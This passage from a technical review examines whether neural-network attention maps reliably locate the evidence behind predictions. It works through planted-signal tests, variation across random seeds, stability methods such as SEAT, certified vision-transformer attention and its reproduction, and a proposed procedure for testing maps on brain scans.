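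The table shows the localisation AUROC on three sets of CT scans and on the planted blocks. Expert labels for individual slices served as the ground truth for the scans.

| Data | Attention | Attention with Normal Guidance | Fixed bell curve over the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head scans | 0.736 | 0.871 | 0.850 |
| Chest scans | 0.558 | 0.866 | 0.780 |
| Abdominal scans | 0.526 | 0.663 | 0.573 |
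| Planted blocks | 0.546 | 0.541 | 0.689 |

On the scans, the penalty greatly improved localisation but raised the classification AUROC by no more than 0.014. Networks with very different maps predicted the labels about equally well, which again shows how little the labels alone determine where attention goes. On the planted blocks, the penalty didn't help. A bell curve makes attention smoother, but it can't move it to the right place if the scores contain too little information about where that is.

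Harvey and colleagues caution that closer agreement with experts doesn't prove that the highlighted slices caused the prediction. They also describe a stronger form of guidance, which they did not test, where the penalty can pull attention towards equal weights on the informative items if those are known during training. For negative bags they suggest equal weights on all items, although they regard the right map for these bags as an open question.

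Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, did train image classifiers with known regions. They call their maps attention, but these are Grad-CAM heatmaps rather than softmax attention weights. For each training image, they used a mask that marks the object and minimised

classification loss + λ × (average heat outside the mask − average heat inside it)

They tested six networks on images of breast tumours, pets and flowers. On new images, they measured the overlap between map and mask, which is the area both cover divided by the area either covers. The overlap was 2% to 14% with ordinary training and 34% to 81% with their method. Average accuracy was higher with the method in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, but one transformer's accuracy on the pets fell from 86.6% to 84.0%. The method made training up to 73% slower and requires a mask for every training image.

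The penalty directly rewards overlap, so the large increase in overlap isn't surprising and doesn't show that the networks used the object more. A penalty on a heatmap could change the map without changing what the network uses, as Pruthi and colleagues' penalty on attention did.

Hundal and colleagues therefore removed pixels from the images, starting with those that had the highest values in the map, and measured the network's confidence. The area under the confidence curve was 13.6% smaller than with ordinary training. When they started from a blank image and added the highest-valued pixels first, the area was 6.4% larger. A general change in confidence can't explain both results, because it would have moved the two areas in the same direction. So the supervised maps were somewhat better guides to the pixels that affected the prediction, but this improvement was much smaller than the improvement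 in overlap. The paper's headline figure of over 35% comes from a comparison with networks whose target regions came from another model, CLIP, and often missed the object.

Giving the network the signal's location during training would defeat the purpose of a planted-signal test, because a good attention map on new inputs would no longer show that attention can find the signal from the labels alone.

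## Do attention maps stay the same when a model is retrained?

Two networks that differ only in their random seed can give the same answer with different attention maps, and training only one of them would not reveal the difference. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (Madhyastha and Jain, 2019) shows a sentence that two such networks classified correctly and with high confidence while attending to completely different words.

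Anyone who reports a map as a finding relies on stability of several kinds:

- *Stability across seeds* means that another training run of the same recipe gives a similar map. Without it, a laboratory that repeats a brain-scan study may find different moments that seem to mark the disease.
- *Stability across settings* means that the map survives other reasonable design choices, such as the size of a layer or the learning rate. Researchers usually choose settings for accuracy, and the map may be a by-product of that choice.
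- *Stability under small changes of input* means that a little scanner noise, or a synonym in a review, leaves the map much the same. This matters most for single cases, because a patient's second scan shouldn't send the doctor to a different region.

Attention maps can change when a model is retrained and still be faithful, because one network may rely on "awful" and a retrained network on "terrible" in the same review. Instability is a bigger problem for claims about the data, such as "these moments distinguish patients from healthy people", which shouldn't depend on the random seed.

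### How much maps differ between seeds

Madhyastha and Jain trained each of their text classifiers with ten random seeds, mostly on datasets that Jain and Wallace had used. On average, 40 to 60% of the most important words by attention weight differed between seeds. They saw similar patterns with gradients and with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around one input, so the problem isn't limited to attention. Accuracy was a poor indicator of these differences because it varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points for their convolutional networks.

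How much attention maps vary between training runs depends on the data. The maps from Wiegreffe and Pinter's eight retrained networks were largely similar for film-review sentences but not for patients without diabetes. In one version of Zhou and colleagues' article test, only one of 11 runs put nearly all its attention on the informative words. Findings about a whole dataset may be steadier than single maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that attribution maps vary with the seed, but the correlations it computed from many Grad-CAM maps were mostly stable when the networks were retrained.

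As a remedy, Madhyastha and Jain averaged a network's parameters over all training steps and restarted each pass through the data from that average. This cut the standard deviation of accuracy by 72% on average. For convolutional networks on the diabetes data, it fell from 2.26 to 0.25 points, though mean accuracy also fell, from 87.4% to 85.9%. These figures describe only the predictions, so the attention maps may still vary between training runs.

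### Bags in which the important items are known

Comparing maps with each other shows that they differ, but not which of them is right. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, therefore retrained networks on data with a known answer. They used multiple-instance learning, with one label for each bag of 250 items. The items came from up to three populations. Population 0 never affects the label, and the other two determine it by one of three rules:

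| Rule | The bag is positive if it contains | Medical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Contains | At least one item from population 1 | A sample with some cancerous cells |
| AND | Items from both population 1 and population 2 | Two kinds of cancer cell that help each other grow |
| XOR | Items from population 1 or population 2, but not both | Two kinds that weaken each other, for example by making the tumour respond better to drugs |

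They applied each rule to three types of data. In the Gaussian data, an item is a list of four random numbers with standard deviation 1, and the populations have means of (0, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, 1). In the image data, an item is a handwritten digit. The 3s belong to population 1, the 9s belong to population 2 in the AND and XOR tasks, and the other digits belong to population 0. In the cell data, an item is a real cell from a breast tumour, described by the amounts of 27 proteins. Two types of basal cell, a sign of more dangerous tumours, make up populations 1 and 2, and luminal cells make up population 0.

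The networks encoded each item separately before attention, so mixing of information between items, which can happen in a recurrent network, can't explain a poor map.

### The area under the ROC curve

Haab and colleagues measured how well each map separated important items from unimportant ones. Suppose we highlight every item whose weight is above some threshold. The *ROC curve* plots the share of important items highlighted against the share of unimportant items highlighted, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the chance that a random important item has a larger weight than a random unimportant one, with ties counting half.

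Suppose a bag has two important items with weights of 0.40 and 0.20, and three unimportant items with weights of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. This gives six pairs of an important and an unimportant item. The important item has the higher weight in every pair except 0.20 and 0.25, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a fully reversed ranking would score 0.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the weights, so a good score shows that the weights contain the right information, but not that a heatmap displays it clearly. If both important items had a weight of 0.21 and the other three about 0.193 each, the AUROC would be 1, but a reader could hardly see the difference on a heatmap.

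### A hundred retrainings of each good setting

Haab and colleagues tried many settings for each task and kept the five with the best accuracy on validation data, which is held back for choosing between models. A researcher who didn't know which items were important would choose the same way. The team then trained each of the five settings 100 times with different seeds and scored the attention maps of positive bags.

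They called a map score below 0.65 poor, and a setting bad if at least 10% of its runs were poor. The table also shows how much map scores varied among the most accurate tenth of a setting's runs, for the steadiest and least steady of the five settings. The last column is the rank correlation between validation accuracy and map score.

| Data | Rule | Mean map score | Bad settings | Spread, steadiest to least steady | Correlation with accuracy |
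|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Contains | 0.75 | 1 of 5 | 0.13 to 0.74 | All runs 100% accurate |
| Gaussian | AND | 0.59 | 5 of 5 | 0.12 to 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian | XOR | 0.72 | 5 of 5 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Digits | Contains | 0.80 | 0 of 5 | 0.13 to 0.41 | −0.03 |
| Digits | AND | 0.69 | 2 of 5 | 0.10 to 0.42 | −0.01 |
| Digits | XOR | 0.84 | 2 of 5 | 0.06 to 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Cells | Contains | 0.76 | 1 of 5 | 0.23 to 0.62 | All runs 100% accurate |
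| Cells | AND | 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0.26 to 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Cells | XOR | 0.77 | 3 of 5 | 0.27 to 0.63 | 0.04 |

The mean scores give attention some support, since all are above chance and most are between 0.7 and 0.85. In the Gaussian "contains" task, the means of the two populations are 2 apart, so a network that scores items one at a time can reach at most Φ(2/√2), or 0.92. An average of 0.75 is a little over halfway from chance to that limit.

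Individual runs differed widely, which the means don't show. In the least steady setting for this task, two networks with perfect validation accuracy had map scores 0.74 apart. The better one scored at most about 0.92, so the worse one must have scored about 0.18 or less. Its maps ranked important items below unimportant ones most of the time, so a researcher who happened to train that network would have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the highlighted items.

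The strong signal helps explain how such a network could still be accurate. About half the items in a positive "contains" bag are important. With θ = 2, R = 125 and L = 250, the ratio θR/√L from the theory of averaging is 15.8, and the best classifier based on a plain average would misclassify fewer than one bag in a hundred trillion. Better attention could hardly improve the predictions, so training did little to favour one map over another. Haab and colleagues report that their results held for other proportions, except extreme ones such as a very small share of one population. A slide with a few tumour patches among thousands may be such a case.

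In seven of the nine tasks, a run's accuracy barely predicted the quality of its map. In the other two, the Gaussian AND and XOR tasks, only the most accurate runs tended to reach the best map scores, but many accurate runs still had lower scores. Discarding the less accurate networks would therefore remove some poor maps and leave others. *Multiple Instance Verification* (2024) scored maps with the same measure and gives an example in which every model predicts the label correctly but the maps differ in quality.

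The variation between runs also depended on the setting. For digits with the XOR rule, map scores among the most accurate runs differed by 0.06 in the steadiest setting and by 0.83 in the least steady one. Both settings were among the five best by validation accuracy, so a researcher could not have used validation accuracy to identify the less steady one.

Gaussian AND had the lowest mean score, 0.59, even though adding up the last three numbers of each item would separate the items with an AUROC of 0.89. The scoring may partly explain the low result. Haab and colleagues counted populations 1 and 2 as equally important, though they acknowledge that importance has no standard definition for AND and XOR. A network that gave its largest weights to population 1 and its smallest to population 2 would therefore score only about 0.5, although its weights would separate all three populations. Attention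 also doesn't always do poorly on AND rules. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) tests attribution methods for transformers on logical rules, and it found plain attention among the three best methods, and by far the best on tasks that combined AND with XOR.

### Averaging the maps of several networks

Because most runs had acceptable maps, Haab and colleagues averaged the attention weights of 20 networks for each bag. The networks used either one setting with different seeds or several good settings. The table shows the percentage of poor maps.

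| Data and rule | One network | 20 networks, one setting | 20 networks, several settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, contains | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Gaussian, AND | 69.3 | 32.0 | 15.3 |
| Gaussian, XOR | 42.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits, contains | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits, AND | 12.3 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Digits, XOR | 11.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cells, all three rules | 6.0 to 10.7 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging eliminated the poor maps in most tasks. For Gaussian AND, however, 32% of the averaged maps were still poor when the averaging used a single setting, and about one in seven when it used several. The 32% is an average over five settings, so the poor maps must have come from at least two of them. Haab and colleagues confirm that averaging within one setting fails badly for some settings, which is a good reason to include several.

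Averaging maps works when the networks make different mistakes. Suppose each network's map is either right or exactly reversed, with equally strong weights. If 10% of runs produce reversed maps, the chance that most of 20 networks are reversed is less than one in a million. If 60% do, that chance is 76%, so the averaged map is more likely to mislead than a single one. Haab and colleagues suspect that the failures come from poor agreement between networks and suggest that majority voting might work better than averaging, but they did not test this.

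An averaged map may be a better guide to the important items, which supports the evidence claim, but it doesn't describe any one of the 20 networks. A hospital that uses a single network needs to know what that network relied on, and averaging its map with 19 others could hide that network's faults. *CAR-MIL* (2026) keeps a single network and changes how it learns to attend. On artificial bags with known evidence, its attention matched the important items better than an ordinary attention network's did.

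### Training a network to have stable attention

Other researchers build stability into the attention itself. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, short for "stable and explainable attention", replace a network's ordinary weights with new ones that must meet three conditions:

1. The new weights give nearly the same prediction as the ordinary weights.
2. The k positions with the largest new weights are mostly the same as the k positions with the largest ordinary weights.
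3. Any small change to the new weights leaves the prediction nearly the same.

Training repeatedly searches for the small change in the weights that alters the prediction most, and the next update reduces that change's effect. The training objective also rewards agreement on the top k words (k = 7).

SEAT's attention maps barely changed when the input changed slightly. Replacing one word with its closest synonym changed BERT's attention weights by an average JSD of 0.315 to 0.628 with ordinary attention, depending on the dataset, and at most 0.000011 with SEAT. F1 fell by no more than 0.005 on any of the four datasets. SEAT also made attention weights more similar across recurrent networks with different seeds on three datasets. In removal tests, it had the highest comprehensiveness for every dataset and architecture, which is better evidence for its maps than stability alone.

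Because of the second condition, SEAT can repeat the mistakes of ordinary attention. If the ordinary map highlights the wrong seven words, a network that meets the condition perfectly will highlight them too. The condition also limits how much SEAT can reduce differences between seeds. Suppose the ordinary maps from two training runs share only three of their top seven words, and each SEAT network copies the top seven from its own run. The two SEAT maps will then also share only three of their top seven words. Their JSD can still fall if the weights become more even, but the top words would differ as much as before. This disagreement would disappear only if all the runs copied one reference map.

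The third condition requires the prediction to stay the same when the map changes, rather than the map to stay the same when the input changes. Hu and colleagues describe the ideal case as one in which changes of any size have no effect. The prediction would then not depend on the weights, which is what Jain and Wallace used as an argument against reading attention as an explanation. In practice, SEAT requires the prediction to be insensitive only to small changes, but the stricter this requirement is, the less the weights matter to the prediction.

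### A mathematical guarantee for images

The same group later sought a guarantee for vision transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of patches. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, call attention "faithful" if, for every image within a distance R of the original, the top k patches overlap by at least a set share and the predicted probabilities stay close. Their method goes through four steps:

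1. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Remove the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to clean noisy images.
3. Compute the attention map and the prediction from the cleaned image.
4. Repeat with new noise and combine the results.

The guarantee comes from the first step. Two slightly different images, x and x′, become hard to tell apart once each has enough noise. The *Rényi divergence*, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is

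α‖x − x′‖² / (2σ²)

for the two noisy images, where α is a constant that selects the version of the measure. Doubling σ therefore cuts the divergence to a quarter. No later computation can increase it, so if it is small enough at the start, the distributions of maps and predictions must also stay close. The price is that more noise destroys more of the image.

Hu and colleagues tested their protective method on photographs from the ImageNet collection, changing each colour value by up to 8/255 in whatever way misled the network most. They compared the maps with outlines of the main objects. For maps that combine attention with gradients and relevance propagation, the protection raised the share of pixels correctly assigned to object or background from 0.73 to 0.76. Raw attention without the protection scored 0.65.

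Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated the ImageNet experiments and confirmed the main trend, with the score rising from 0.73 to 0.77. For raw attention, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.67 in one transformer but fell from 0.66 to 0.60 in another.

Kurek and colleagues also found a regular pattern in the original results for three models and six methods. Going from one method to the next usually raises a score by exactly 0.02, and going from one model to the next raises it by exactly 0.01. All but two of the 144 numbers fit a few fixed steps like these. Measured scores are rarely so even, and the differences in the reproduction were irregular. They asked for the current code but never received it, so the original figures still lack a full independent check.

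One theorem says that the predicted class can't change if the divergence is at or below a certain limit. Kurek and colleagues show that the proof fails when the divergence exactly equals the limit. Making the inequality strict fixes this. Their objection to the theorem about the required noise is more serious. Guaranteeing that the top patches stay the same requires knowing the smallest divergence that could change them, but they found that the original proof calculates the smallest divergence among maps that still meet the requirement. Their corrected proof requires σ² to exceed two quantities, although their restated theorem prints the inequality the wrong way round, so that zero noise would seem to be enough.

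This leaves the calculated safe distance R in doubt. Hu and colleagues had tested it by attacking images at distances beyond R, and succeeded in 23% of cases at 1.5 times R and 64% at twice R. These results are consistent with R being a useful limit for these images, but they don't fix the proof.

The method is also slow. In the reproduction, computing the maps took about ten hours instead of one, even with only two noisy copies of each image. Hu and colleagues mention 100,000 repetitions as an example. At their speed of 0.32 seconds per copy, that would take almost nine hours for a single image.

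### A stable map can be wrong

Even a flawless proof would guarantee only stability. The argument about noise applies to any network placed after the noise, including one that attends to the background instead of the object. A program that highlighted the centre of every image and always predicted "dog" would meet the definition of "faithful" attention for any distance R. Kurek and colleagues make a similar objection and prefer to call such a transformer robust rather than faithful.

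Agreement between seeds has the same limitation. Every network trained on pen-marked cancer slides might highlight the ink, in which case the maps would agree but be wrong about where the disease is. Maps can also be consistently wrong about what networks use. For example, networks retrained with Pruthi and colleagues' penalty would probably give the pronouns almost no attention each time, while still using them to make predictions.

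## What does success on planted signals say about real data?

Mahmood and colleagues meant their keyword test to support a conclusion about brain scans:

1. The network attended mostly to the second that contained the word "cat".
2. A patient's scan is like one of these clips, with the disease in place of the word.
3. So the moments that the network attends to in a scan are the ones that distinguish patients from healthy people.

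Even with perfect keyword scores, the conclusion would follow only if clips and scans were alike in the ways that affect attention (step 2).

### How a scan may differ from a clip

| | "Cat" clips | Resting scans of people with and without schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the signal | Word and noise scaled to the same amplitude | Unknown |
| Compactness | Half a second or less of a two-second clip | Unknown, possibly the whole scan |
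| Number of signals | One | Unknown, possibly different ones in different patients |
| Interactions | None, because the word alone determines the label | Unknown, possibly combinations of brain regions or moments |
| Number of examples | 3,030 | 311 |

High accuracy on the scans wouldn't fill in the unknown entries. In the earlier model of a pattern of strength θ at R of L positions, a classifier that averages all positions has a signal-to-noise ratio of θR/√L. Its AUROC is Φ(ratio/√2). The scans have 157 time points, and the network's AUROC for schizophrenia is 0.844, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.43. Very different signals would give this ratio:

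| Time points with the pattern | Strength at each | Best possible AUROC for locating them, scoring each time point alone |
|---|---|---|
| 157 | 0.11 | None, because every time point has the pattern |
| 40 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 2.24 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 17.9 | 1.00 |

If the pattern occurs at eight time points, a good attention map can mark them. If it occurs at 40, even the best map of this kind will often rank a time point without the pattern above one that has it. If it occurs everywhere, no time point is more important than another, but the map may still have peaks.

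Some evidence suggests that resting scans are nearer the top of this table. Kim and colleagues trained a network to tell women's resting scans from men's, then removed its components one after another. Removing temporal attention lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.6% and left the AUROC at 0.93. Mahmood and colleagues report that their AUROC fell by up to 5% without temporal attention. Attention would probably help more if the evidence lay in a few moments that a plain average dilutes, although a network may also fail to learn where those moments are.

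With too few examples, a network may also fail to learn which positions to score highly. A closer imitation of the scans would use about 300 clips and a much quieter word. It might also use a label that depends on two words together, since rules of that kind made some attention maps less reliable when networks were retrained.

### Eight time points from a brain scan

Mahmood and colleagues also tested attention on the scans themselves. After training the network, they ranked the time points of each scan by attention and kept the top 5%, about eight of 157. They computed the final connection table, W_f, from those time points alone and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict the diagnosis from it. They did the same with the bottom 5%. The table gives the AUROC on test scans.

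| Time points | Classifier | Schizophrenia | Dementia | Autism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Original network | 0.844 | 0.720 | 0.650 |
| Top 5% | Logistic regression | 0.835 | 0.713 | 0.642 |
| Bottom 5% | Logistic regression | 0.566 | 0.548 | 0.532 |

The top 5% did almost as well as the full network on all three datasets. With 311 people, an AUROC near 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the 0.009 gap for schizophrenia is negligible. Mahmood and colleagues conclude that the network accurately finds the important time points. Their result does show that the eight highest-weighted tables, multiplied by their weights, are enough to match the network's performance.

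But the experiment doesn't test a random 5% of the tables. If eight randomly chosen tables also gave an AUROC of 0.83, the ranking would be no better than chance at picking informative tables. The bottom 5% are a poor substitute, because W_f multiplies each table by its attention weight. Suppose one entry in the tables is 0.30 for patients and 0.20 for healthy people. Multiplying by a weight of 0.001 shrinks the difference from 0.1 to 0.0001, and a logistic regression with the usual penalty on large coefficients would hardly use it. The bottom 5% could therefore classify poorly because their weights are tiny, even if the original tables are as informative as the rest.

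The weights could also help the top 5% regardless of which moments were chosen. Each row of a connection table comes from a softmax and sums to 1, so each row of W_f sums to the total of the selected attention weights. That total can differ between people because the formula for temporal attention has no softmax. If the network tends to compute larger weights for patients, the logistic regression can predict the diagnosis from the size of the weights alone.

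The eight tables can contain information from the whole scan, not just 5% of it, because a bidirectional recurrent network processes all 157 time points before the attention layer computes any table. Suppose the difference between patients and healthy people is spread evenly over the scan, with a strength of 0.11 at each time point. Eight independent time points would give an AUROC of only about 0.59, but a single hidden state summarizing the whole scan could give 0.844. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that their method could lead to discarding unrelated time points, but those time points may be necessary for computing the tables the method keeps.

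A stronger test would cut the scan before the network reads it, keeping only the attended stretches in one version and random stretches of the same lengths in another. It would then train a new classifier on each version. If the attended stretches gave clearly better predictions, the information would have to come from those parts of the scan.

### Series that influence one another

Planted signals can also be more complex than a single word. In *Benchmarking Attention-Based Interpretability of Deep Learning in Multivariate Time Series Predictions*, Barić, Fumić and colleagues (2021) generated ten time-series datasets from known rules. They trained four kinds of attention network to forecast the next value from the previous ten steps, then compared the attention weights with the rules.

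Most forecasts were good, but the weights were often wrong. In one dataset with five independent series, each value depended on its own series three and seven steps earlier. A network called seq2graph gave the five series average weights between 0.18 and 0.22, close to the 0.20 that equal weighting would give. Its weights over time were larger at the start of the window than at the two correct steps.

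IMV-LSTM, a recurrent network, had the best results. It keeps a separate hidden state for each series, so a weight on a hidden state is easier to trace back to an input. The table shows how well its weights identified the series that mattered.

| Rule | Did attention identify the right series? |
|---|---|
| Each series depends on its own past | Yes, clearly |
| Two series each depend on the other's past | Yes, but with only a weak preference |
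| Two series copy different sources depending on a switch | No, it pointed to each series' own past |
| Two chaotic series each depend on their own past | Almost |
| A third series averages earlier values of the two chaotic ones | No |

Even IMV-LSTM was poor at identifying the right moments, because its weights over time were biased toward the end of the window. Barić and colleagues suspect that recurrent layers cause such biases. A brain-scan model with a similar bias would give high weight to the beginning or end of many scans, and a reader might mistake this for a finding about the disease.

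In the switching dataset, two series copied a control series if it had been above 0.5 five steps earlier, and copied another series otherwise. All four networks forecast this dataset badly, with errors of 0.18 to 0.30, compared with about 0.03 or less on the seven simpler datasets. They may not have learned the rule, in which case no faithful map could have shown it.

Easier forecasts did not guarantee better maps. The chaotic series follow the logistic map, where each new value depends on an earlier value x:

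new value = r x (1 − x)

With r = 1.5, the series settles at one third, because 1.5 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 1/3. A network can then predict one third whatever the input, and IMV-LSTM's weights were completely wrong although its error was practically zero. With r near 3.57, the series becomes chaotic, so the network needs the right earlier value, and IMV-LSTM's weights were almost correct. Planting a signal that is too easy to predict may make attention look worse than it would on a harder task. But a harder task doesn't guarantee correct weights, since the weights for the average of the two chaotic series were wrong despite very accurate forecasts.

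Barić and colleagues judged the maps by comparing plots, and most of the IMV-LSTM results come from three training runs. In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026) scored importance values numerically. They simulated hourly electricity demand with daily, weekly and yearly patterns and gave the networks several other variables, two of which were pure noise.

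One of their networks, a temporal fusion transformer, has a layer that assigns a weight to each input variable, such as the hour of the day. These weights are therefore not temporal attention. The network forecast as accurately as any other in the comparison, but its importance values did not resemble the true ones. They were off by 8.0 percentage points on average and gave some importance to the noise. Importance values from SHAPformer, which Hertel and colleagues designed to forecast with any part of its input missing, were off by 1.6 points.

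However, the temporal fusion transformer's weights were not unusually inaccurate. PermutationSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, was also off by 8.0 points when Hertel and colleagues applied it to an ordinary transformer. Their ground truth describes how the data were generated, but a network may make the same forecasts in another way. For example, it can infer the hour from when the day of the week changes and ignore the hour variable. The temporal fusion transformer's weights could therefore differ from the ground truth and still correctly show which inputs the network used.

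That explanation is less reassuring for someone who wants to learn about the data. On real electricity demand, the temporal fusion transformer's importance values had an average standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points across five training runs, compared with 1.6 for SHAPformer. Two researchers who each trained the transformer once could easily have reported different rankings of the variables.

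### Real recordings with known timing

For some real recordings, the timing of events is known. In the Human Connectome Project, volunteers performed seven kinds of task in a scanner, including memory, language and movement tasks, in blocks that alternated with rest or a control activity. Kim and colleagues trained their network to identify the task from the scan. It was right 99.2% of the time, and its temporal attention followed the blocks in all seven tasks, although the training labels contained no information about timing.

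This is better evidence for temporal attention on scans than a word in café noise, because both the signal and the noise are real. But Kim and colleagues show attention averaged over all the volunteers and don't score individual scans. The blocks can appear in that average only if people followed roughly the same timetable, so a network could have learned the usual times of the blocks without detecting them in each scan. Training on random slices of the scans made those times harder to learn. A further test would be to cut a different amount from the start of each scan and check whether the attention moves with the blocks.

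Task scans are also an easier case than resting scans of patients. They contain long, repeated blocks, and the dataset had 7,450 scans. Even a network that received a single connection table per scan, with no timing information, identified 93.9% of the tasks. Success here supports using attention to find strong, block-like activity, but it is little evidence that attention can find a weak difference between patients and healthy people at rest.

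A different network gave a less convincing map for the same seven kinds of task. In *Attend and Decode*, Nguyen, Ng and colleagues (2020) classified short sequences recorded during a task, without rest periods, with up to 97.2% accuracy. Their original model had eight attention heads, so they trained a version with one head to get a single map. They averaged its weights over correctly classified test scans and found that the seventh frame had a strong influence in every task.

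Nguyen and colleagues suggest this reflects the delay between brain activity and the change in blood oxygen that the scanner measures. At 0.72 seconds per frame, the seventh frame comes four to five seconds after the start, which is a plausible delay. But a network that gave position 7 a high weight regardless of the input would produce the same map.

Their movement scans could help separate these explanations. These scans had only 16 frames, and Nguyen and colleagues repeated short sequences to reach the required length. The map covers 32 frames, so frame 23 of a movement scan is a copy of frame 7. If the frame's content attracts attention, frame 23 should also have a high weight. If only frame 7 stands out, its position must be part of the reason. Nguyen and colleagues mention only frame 7.

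For speech, people can mark the important moments by ear. Heritage, Resti and colleagues (2026), in *XSQ-AST*, asked 40 listeners to highlight faults in 30 recordings of synthetic speech. They compared the highlights with maps from a transformer that predicts quality ratings for whole recordings. The median AUROC for separating highlighted moments from the rest was 0.496 for raw attention, no better than chance. It was 0.626 for attention flow, 0.662 for a version of Grad-CAM and 0.666 for attention rollout.

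The three better methods gave real information about where the faults were, but far from enough to locate each one reliably. Their scores might be lower on ordinary recordings, because Heritage and colleagues picked samples with brief faults and sharply peaked maps. The best method also depended on the fault. Grad-CAM scored higher than rollout for problems with loudness (0.861 against 0.690) but lower for an unnatural tone colour (0.501 against 0.741).

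The listeners' highlights show which moments sounded wrong to people, so they test the evidence claim. A quality model may also react to faults that listeners miss. Still, displaying this transformer's raw attention as a map of audible faults would have misled readers. A good result on planted words from DECENNT, a network with a very different design, would not have revealed this problem.

### A procedure for testing one's own model

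Researchers can get more relevant evidence by planting signals in their own kind of data and using the same network, settings and number of examples as in the real study. For resting brain scans, the procedure could look like this:

1. Take scans of healthy people and label them at random, so that nothing in the original scans predicts the label. The 1,093 resting scans that Kim and colleagues used would be more than enough to match the schizophrenia study.
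2. Plant a pattern in the positive scans that resembles the suspected effect of the disease. For example, add the same small fluctuation to two brain regions for 20 seconds, so that their activity rises and falls together. Choose the time at random, including times near the beginning and end.
3. Plant a decoy in the negative scans, such as fluctuations of the same size that are unrelated in the two regions. The network then can't use the editing itself to predict the label.
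4. Vary the strength and duration of the pattern, and include a version in which the label depends on two patterns together.
5. Train the network with many seeds at each setting. If one run in ten produces a bad map, 20 runs will miss the problem 12% of the time and 30 runs will miss it 4% of the time.
6. Score every map against the planted location, treating each scan as one observation, and compare the results with those of simpler maps.

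Some settings in step 4 should make the network about as accurate as it is on the real diagnosis. A test that used only an obvious signal would not show how the maps behave at that accuracy. On Harvey and colleagues' planted blocks, ordinary attention classified the bags about as well as DECENNT classifies dementia, but it barely located the blocks. The settings that match the real accuracy should include both strong, brief patterns and weak, long ones, because both can lead to the same accuracy.

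The simpler maps in step 6 rule out different explanations for a good score:

| Comparison | What it means if attention scores no better |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | The map doesn't help to locate the signal |
| Random maps with equally wide peaks | The peaks may fall on the signal by luck |
| The average attention map, used for every scan | Attention may just prefer certain times |
| A gradient map from the same network | Attention has no advantage over a standard alternative |

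The next step is to test whether the network uses what its attention map highlights. Planted data makes this easier because the original scans still exist. Restoring the original 20 seconds where the signal was planted should change the prediction. If it doesn't, the network probably used something else, and its map can't count as a success or a failure. If the prediction changes, one can restore the 20 seconds with the most attention, rerun the whole network and compare the effect with that of restoring a random 20 seconds.

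A real patient's scan has no healthy original to restore, so researchers can instead replace the attended stretches with stretches from healthy people's scans and compare the effect with that of replacing random stretches of the same length. They should first test this method on parts of the planted scans that contain no signal. If the predictions change there too, the network is reacting to the joins or to the mismatch between two people, and the replacement method needs to improve.

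The comparison on real scans should cover all the training runs. If, in most runs, replacing attended stretches changes the predicted diagnosis more than replacing random ones, that is direct evidence that the attended stretches affect the network's predictions. If the two have the same effect, good results on planted signals are not enough to justify presenting the map as an explanation of the diagnosis.
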